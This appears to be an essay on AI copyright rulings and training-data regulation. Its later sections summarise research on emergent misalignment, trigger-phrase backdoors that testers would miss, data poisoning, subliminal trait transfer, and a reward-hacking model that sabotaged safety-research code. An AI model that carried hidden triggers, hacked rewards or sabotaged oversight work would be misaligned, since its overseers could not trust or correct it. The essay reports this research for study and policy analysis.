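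The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported the ruling, the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. The headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with their owner.

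ROSS mainly argued that the headnotes were only an intermediate step, since users saw nothing but public law. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but thought that both companies used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law. They called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

ROSS also cited the Google Books litigation, in which Google had scanned whole libraries to build a search tool. The court replied that Google's tool could send readers to buy the books, while ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. In another line of cases, software companies had to copy code to reach its unprotected functions. ROSS did not need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions. It used the headnotes because they were quicker.

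The trial judge, Bibas, decided that the amount taken favoured ROSS because, as the law firm Finnegan summarised his ruling, this factor depends on how much of the work reaches the public. The appeals court counted the same factor against ROSS because the company had taken more than it needed and each headnote was a complete work, even though ROSS had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes.

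The appeals court also found market harm, because ROSS intended its product as a substitute and some law firms had switched to it. The harm came from the product as a whole, since anyone was free to publish the individual passages it returned. A rule based only on output similarity would have cleared ROSS. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) had found Bibas's earlier decision puzzling for this reason.

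Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026) reads the decision more broadly in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

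Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got merger wrong. Merger denies copyright protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, and there may be only a few concise ways to state a legal rule. The objection is weaker for these 2,243 headnotes, because ROSS's questions followed the editors' wording rather than the judges', so each point had already been worded in at least two ways. The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would be protected.

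The decision may not be final. ROSS asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The company also reportedly planned to seek Supreme Court review, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026). ROSS closed its platform in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, so a win would come too late to save the product.

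### Pirated books and competing books

Two federal judges in California had already ruled on generative models in June 2025, a few days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup treated the company's acts separately. He considered training language models on books fair use because the models served to write new text. Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he did not excuse the company for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, even if it later used some of them for training.

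Claude's outputs mattered to the ruling on training. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing text, and Anthropic had filtered Claude's outputs to prevent this. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He rejected the complaint that Claude would help people write competing books, comparing it to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

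Alsup then allowed a class action over the pirated library, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so in theory the company risked more than $70 billion. The settlement covered past conduct and did not release claims about outputs. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling that training was fair use.

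A rule about how developers acquire books is fairly easy to obey, at least for books on sale. At an assumed $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought the same 480,000 titles for under $10 million, plus the cost of scanning them. Because obeying the rule costs so little, it also brings authors little money. Each would receive the royalty on one sale, however much the model learned from the book or competed with it.

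Judge Vince Chhabria paid more attention to competition in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued over the use of their books to train Llama. Chhabria found the use highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he said he did so because the authors had made the wrong arguments and presented too little evidence. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases.

Chhabria considered three ways in which Llama might harm the market for the books. First, it might reproduce them, but it had produced no more than about 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed to extract text. That is consistent with the later finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of *Sandman Slim*. Second, it might deprive authors of fees for licensing their books as training data, but this assumes that they are entitled to such fees, which was the question he had to answer.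 Third, it might dilute the market with large numbers of works that compete with the originals without copying them. He took dilution seriously, particularly for genres such as romance and spy novels, but the authors had offered almost no evidence of it.

Under the dilution theory, the effect of lawful outputs can count against training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers buy a million spy novels a year, spread equally over 1,000 titles, and a model adds another 1,000 titles that sell just as well but don't resemble the old ones. If readers buy no more books in total, sales of each human-written title fall from 1,000 copies to 500. An output-based rule that tests for similarity would not prohibit any of the new novels.

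This theory is weak on causation. Other books would have served as well as Kadrey's, as with the conventional thriller under Liang and Lu's test, so most of the lost sales would not depend on any one author's work. A court could answer that training on all the books together harms all their authors, but it would then be judging the whole dataset rather than one claimant's share. Chhabria also openly disagreed with Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren, because teaching a child does not let one person produce countless competing works with little effort.

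Neither ruling binds other courts, and *Kadrey* applies only to the thirteen authors who sued. Chhabria postponed deciding a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model counts as a copy of the works it has learned, its developer may infringe copyright by distributing or keeping it, even if nobody ever asks it for one of those works. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model is such a copy.

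The London case was *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that Stability had copied its photographs for training and that Stable Diffusion produced infringing pictures. It dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped the output claim because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the infringing pictures. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available for download.

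Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy can be intangible but must at some point have contained a copy of the work. On the evidence before her, Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs, so the model was not an infringing copy even if making it had involved copying. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

In Munich, the German music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had produced all or large parts of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The regional court reasoned that the texts were too long and distinctive for coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. It held that memorised lyrics in the weights are a reproduction under copyright law, even though they are stored as numbers, and that ChatGPT's answers were further reproductions.

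OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to prepare and analyse training data, but held that it does not cover memorisation, because retaining whole lyrics in a model goes beyond extracting information about them and interferes with the owner's ability to sell the work. The judgment was a first-instance decision and was open to appeal when issued.

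The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. The English judge had evidence that the model contained no copies, while the German judges saw outputs that were hard to explain unless the model in their case did. The courts also applied different laws. The English reasoning would allow a different result if a claimant showed that Stable Diffusion could reproduce a particular photograph almost exactly.

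GEMA's second case, against the music generator Suno, reached judgment on 31 July 2026. GEMA again relied on the system's outputs, alleging that simple prompts had yielded recordings close in melody, harmony and rhythm to hits such as Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". Such resemblance is weaker evidence of training than verbatim lyrics, for the reasons that came up in the cases against Sheeran and Katy Perry.

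### Answers drawn from the live web

An AI product can also copy a work that wasn't used in training. Many chatbots search the web while answering and add what they find to the user's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, is mainly about copying of this kind. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), it alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles between June 2023 and May 2024, and that Google had also trained on them. The company relies on a right, related to copyright, that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications.

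An Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) recommended that the court decline to answer the two questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because, in his view, training is not an online use of a press publication. He also gave what he called a provisional view that training involves copying, that the text and data mining exception applies, and that the three-step test does not call for reading that exception more narrowly.

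He was less favourable to Google on Gemini's answers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a chatbot can infringe by giving an answer that lets readers skip the article, or by scraping an article from behind a paywall. Anyone may still use the facts in an article. Only the first kind depends on what the answer contains, because a system that gets past a paywall has already copied the article before it starts writing.

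Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes it much easier to prove which source a system used. The system can record the address of each page it fetches, so a court doesn't have to infer access from the wording of the answer. A publisher can lose its claim about training for lack of evidence and still win on retrieval, and Like Company may be in that position.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, questions the opinion's economics. He counts 34 premises about markets, 18 of them unsourced, and objects that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain. If they cannot, a right to refuse may bring them little money. The opinion does not bind the judges (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026), and the case was still before the court in mid-November.

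### Who answers for an infringing output?

A provider's terms do not ordinarily bind the owner of a copied work, so a court has to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible.

US courts begin by asking who made the copy. Under the volitional conduct doctrine, a person infringes directly only if their own conduct causes the copying, so owning equipment that somebody else uses is not enough. In 2008 the Second Circuit applied this to Cablevision, a cable company whose customers could record programmes on its servers, and held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy. But in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers through thousands of tiny aerials. The majority held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, although each subscriber started the stream.

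In his *Aereo* dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia compared a copy shop with a video-on-demand service. He reasoned that the shop does not infringe directly when a customer copies a book, because the customer chooses what to copy, whereas the video service does because it chooses the films it offers. Generative AI can resemble either business. A user who pastes in a chapter and asks the chatbot to repeat it is like the customer at the photocopier. But a user who asks for a bedtime story and gets a memorised one did not choose that work and probably does not know it exists, while the developer put it in the model. So the prompt, which matters for proving memorisation, may also help to decide who is liable.

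If the user is the direct infringer, the provider might still be liable for contributing to the infringement. The Supreme Court narrowed this form of liability in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The court held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe, not merely if it knows that they do. Claimants can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or designed the service for it.

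A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so after *Cox* its provider probably does not become a contributory infringer by ignoring complaints that users obtain copies of songs. That gives copyright owners more reason to argue that the provider itself makes the copies. They can still allege vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can control the infringement and profits directly from it. For either claim, they can point out that Cox carried files its customers chose, whereas an AI developer selects its model's training data.

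The Munich court held OpenAI, not ChatGPT's users, responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, built and trained the models, and run the service, and the prompts had been simple. In *Getty*, the English judge likewise rejected Stability's argument that users were responsible for Getty-style watermarks in generated pictures, reasoning that Stability controlled the training images. That was a trade mark claim, which does not require proof of copying, and it succeeded for only a few early outputs.

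Neither ruling deals with a deployer that builds a product on another company's model. Such a firm did not choose the training data and may not know what is in it, but it decides which outputs to block and earns money from the service. In the Munich case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer. With downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion, there may be no deployer, and if the model is not itself a copy, the copyright owner may have to pursue individual users.

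### Where evidence about training and outputs overlaps

American judges have so far refused to treat an output as infringing merely because the model trained on the claimant's work. In November 2023 Judge Chhabria dismissed the theory that every Llama output was an unauthorised adaptation of the claimants' books, because they had identified no output that resembled one. Judges in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Tremblay v. OpenAI* rejected claims about outputs for similar reasons. Claimants must plausibly allege substantial similarity, so the kind of dependence Liang and Lu describe is not enough.

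Claims do go ahead when authors can point to an output. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss a claim against OpenAI, because a jury could find a detailed ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. He left the question of fair use for later. In such a case, training is the evidence of copying, and the output shows how much the system took. The defence of independent creation, which would decide Case A, has therefore played little part in these lawsuits, since most claimants sue over works they already have reason to think the developer used.

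Outputs can also affect whether the training was lawful, as the table shows.

| Case | What the court judged | How outputs affected the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | Copying headnotes to write training memos | Users saw no headnotes, but the product competed with Westlaw |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training, scanning and downloading | The absence of infringing outputs supported fair use for training but did not excuse the pirated library |
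| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Training on thirteen authors' books | Extracts were short, and the authors had little evidence of lost sales |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Lyrics in the model and in its answers | Recited lyrics proved memorisation and were themselves infringing |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | Making the model available in Britain | Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs, and watermarks supported a trade mark claim |

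In the Munich case, the outputs were evidence that the model's weights contained the lyrics. In the American cases, outputs were also part of the legal test, because fair use depends partly on how the use affects the market for the original work. A developer may therefore not know whether its training was lawful until people have used the model and the effect on publishers' sales is known. It can reduce the legal risk by filtering outputs, as Anthropic did. Under the German reasoning, a filter would stop further copies from reaching users but would not remove the lyrics from the weights.

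In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) warns against treating training and output as one stage. He was responding to the March 2026 hearing in *Like Company*, where Szpunar suggested that a court might have to look at the whole series of acts behind an alleged infringement to find out where the damage occurred. Szpunar compared this to a book that someone prints without permission in one country and distributes in another. Google's lawyer replied that copyright consists of separate rights, and that a court should examine each act under the law that governs it.

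Guadamuz agrees with Google. He compares training to reading a copy of a book in one country and then reciting or summarising it in another. The recitation may infringe, but it is a different act from the copying. He argues that if courts treated the two as one act, they could count patterns in a model's weights as copies and any later use of the model as an extension of its training, even if the output reproduced no protected expression. Training may also be lawful where it takes place and unlawful elsewhere. An answer that draws on the live web may have nothing to do with the training data.

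His claim that a model contains no copies "as such" is too broad. Some models can reproduce whole books, and the Munich court had good evidence that OpenAI's models had retained the lyrics. But his case for analysing training and outputs separately doesn't depend on that claim. Someone who lawfully memorises a poem may still infringe copyright by reciting it on stage. A court can treat the recitation as evidence that they had read the poem and still judge the reading and the performance separately.

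In his written opinion, Szpunar separated training from the chatbot's use of articles more clearly than his questions at the hearing had suggested. He gave separate answers on which country's law could apply to each. If the court follows him, a Hungarian judge could hold Google liable for an answer that Gemini gives in Budapest without deciding whether Google trained the model lawfully elsewhere.

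## Do rules on training data and process prevent harmful outputs?

Rules on training can prevent harmful outputs caused by material that developers can recognise and leave out. They work much less well when a model learns something harmful from data that looks harmless. The copyright cases judged training after it had happened, one lawsuit at a time. The EU and California also have laws that bind developers in advance, whether or not a model ever harms anyone.

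### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Article 10 covers the data for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must document where the data came from and how they prepared it, and look for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination.

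Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Among other things, the summary must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of scraped content, though small companies can give a shorter list.

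Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial prompts, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The data standards in Article 10 do not apply yet, so nobody can say from experience whether they improve outputs. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that developers need were late, as were the national bodies that should supervise developers. The Omnibus did not postpone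 the duties on general-purpose models, and ComplexDiscovery, a legal news site, reported that the AI Office was still due to take up its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus also made it easier to check for bias. Finding out whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive data. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions. The Omnibus extended permission to deployers and to developers of other systems, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. They may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do and if they delete it afterwards. Legislators included deployers because a deployer's own actions can introduce bias even when the training data is good.

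### California's two laws

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires only disclosure. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a developer must post a high-level summary of its training data before it offers Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update to one. The summary must cover twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, their rough size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic (program-generated) data. The law applies to developers of any size and exempts only some security, aviation and defence systems.

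Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) summarises the legislature's own analysis, which gave the law's aim as helping consumers compare systems and decide how far to trust them. A developer can comply by disclosing that its data contain personal information, without removing any. The law can affect outputs only indirectly, for example if customers choose a model with better data or a copyright owner acts on a disclosure.

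Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, regulates process. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new frontier model before release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

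*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. The weakness is that a company can write an undemanding safety framework and follow it faithfully. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and think the state still needs better ways to evaluate models.

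### What the first disclosures revealed

The first disclosures under AB 2013 were vague. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged their data might include copyrighted material but gave little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the total at trillions of tokens. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which would describe almost any commercial language model.

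*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) discusses whether an illustrator could find out if xAI's Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary California requires might give her a dataset's source and collection dates, but the law does not require a searchable list of works. She would still need the developer's records to prove copying.

Model Republic's newsletter article *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reported that a detection program rated the disclosure as almost certainly AI-written. The file's title also still contained the word "DRAFT". Neither fact shows that the contents are wrong, though the leftover "DRAFT" suggests that the company did not take much care with it.

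The law is partly to blame, because it does not define "high-level", sets up no compliance mechanism and contains nothing on trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. Developers regard how they choose and treat data as among their most valuable secrets, as PYMNTS explains, so they have good reason to disclose as little as they can. Enforcement would most likely come through California's general law against unfair competition.

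xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and would force it to give up trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the law on the ground that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

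The European summaries ought to be more useful because the template is more specific. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before the AI Office's enforcement role was due to begin, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed in September. A newspaper can learn from a list of the largest domains that a developer scraped its site heavily, but a freelance writer can't learn whether a particular article was included, and a small website may fall below the cut-off. One summary can also cover many versions of a model, since OpenAI applies the GPT-6 Astra summary to all later releases of that model.

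### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to go much further than California. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how carefully companies build the technology, and proposes five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) describes them in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

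Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One way to do this is to require a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. The last principle would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

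Amodei argues for mandatory rules because a single reckless company could endanger everyone, however careful the others were. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and moved the training of its next model from November to January. These steps show that a company can accept some delay, but not that the delay makes its models' outputs safer.

The proposals would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, and large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside the company. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Amodei's essay would let the government act against an "unacceptable risk to the public",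 which seems to be a lower threshold. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems | Use suitable data and check it for bias | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
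| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary | Applies |
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Applies |
| AB 2013 | Developers offering generative AI to Californians | Publish a summary of training data | Applies, under challenge in court |
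| SB 53 | Mainly developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Applies |
| Amodei's principles | Frontier developers | Assess risks, pass outside tests, admit evaluators, observe speed limits | Proposal |

### Computing power as a trigger

Two of these laws use computing power to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

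operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold, yet the model reproduced almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, so the same formula gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

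Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend computing power as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with what a model can do. They do not think it should determine which safeguards a model needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is more sceptical because the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly as developers get more out of smaller models. Both positions allow using a threshold to choose which models to examine, but neither supports treating a model below the threshold as safe.

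### When narrow training has broad effects

A rule on training data depends on inspectors being able to connect the data to the behaviour it causes. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *Emergent Misalignment* where this is difficult. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which a user asked for help with a program and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

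The model also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave a bored user dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The lower figure is a better guide to the model's general behavior, though 6% would still be alarming in a product.

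The researchers then changed only the users' requests, so that each user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this new dataset showed almost no broad misbehaviour, even though the answers contained the same flawed code. An inspector searching for security flaws would have found the same number in both datasets. They differed in what the exchanges implied about the assistant, which deceived its users in the original dataset and helped them in the new one.

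Testing the finished model would catch the problem in many but not all cases. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved often when the phrase was present, but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

Later work by some of the same researchers used even less objectionable data. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's tastes and life. Each answer was harmless and fitted many people, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. A model fine-tuned on them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Checking each item separately would have given no reason to remove any of them.

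A training procedure can sometimes cause harmful outputs even without bad data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to train it on real tasks that it could cheat on. Once it learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other settings, including trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour. A rule could now require that precaution, but a legislature could hardly have thought of it before the experiment.

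Developers who notice the problem can easily repair such models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

These results also show that regulators can learn little about fine-tuning from a threshold for computing power. If someone fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each, one pass through the examples takes about 8 × 10^17 operations by the formula above, roughly one eight-millionth of what the original training run needed.

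### Traits that pass through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. They instructed a "teacher" model, a small version of GPT-4.1, to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

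The same thing happened with harmful traits. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers. AI classifiers could not reliably identify which numbers carried a trait.

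A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this is possible. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. The teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Raising the teacher's b to 1 gives it a preference for owls and also changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 1. The student then learns only to answer 1 to that question. Training adjusts both weights equally, because both affect the answer equally, and ends with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training included no questions about them.

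Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, and will usually move it closer. The proof does not cover models that start from different weights, and in the experiments the traits generally did not transfer between unrelated models. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the prompts was often enough to suppress the effect even between related models.

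The risk is fairly specific, but it matters for disclosure because developers often train new models on the outputs of their earlier ones. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data. It would be more useful to know which model generated the data and whether that model shares an origin with the new one. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra does include a related fact, that the model is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier one.

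### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The strongest evidence for controlling training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on all of this text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology, and in some versions an AI classifier then decided which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest filter removed roughly 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

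The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions that test knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can train away a learned refusal but cannot easily teach the model the missing facts.

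A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put into its prompt, so a chatbot with web search might find what its training left out. A well-funded attacker could also train on more than 300 million tokens, which is only about 0.05% of the original training data. The models were small by current standards, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from general science.

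An early follow-up suggests that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, filtering had the same effect as cutting the computing power spent on learning medicine about 7,000-fold. The models could still learn to respond sensibly to medical questions, for example by declining to answer.

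Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. A model that was never trained on a laboratory protocol will struggle to reproduce it, but bad behaviour can arise from material that nobody would think to remove. Pretraining data still influence behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it. Much of the relevant material is ordinary writing about AI, including fiction and news, so a government that ordered developers to leave it out would be regulating which opinions a model may be trained on.

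Even a good filter misses some harmful documents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dataset of a billion documents contains 50,000 harmful ones, and that a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. The developer loses about 50 million harmless documents and keeps 500 harmful ones. Those 500 may be too few for a model to learn a subject from, but a small number of documents can still do harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model, although the trigger only made the models produce gibberish.

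### When the harm is in the data

Some training data cause harm regardless of what the model outputs. In 2023 Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION's largest dataset contained links to thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse. Other organisations confirmed over a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned version. Anyone who had downloaded the images for training would have held illegal material. Each copy harms the children shown, and testing the finished model's outputs would not undo that harm.

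A model's outputs can also become training data. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a proposed class action in California alleging that xAI knowingly let Grok create abusive images and then used them for further training. If the allegations are true, a rule that applied only to what Grok showed users would miss part of the wrongdoing.

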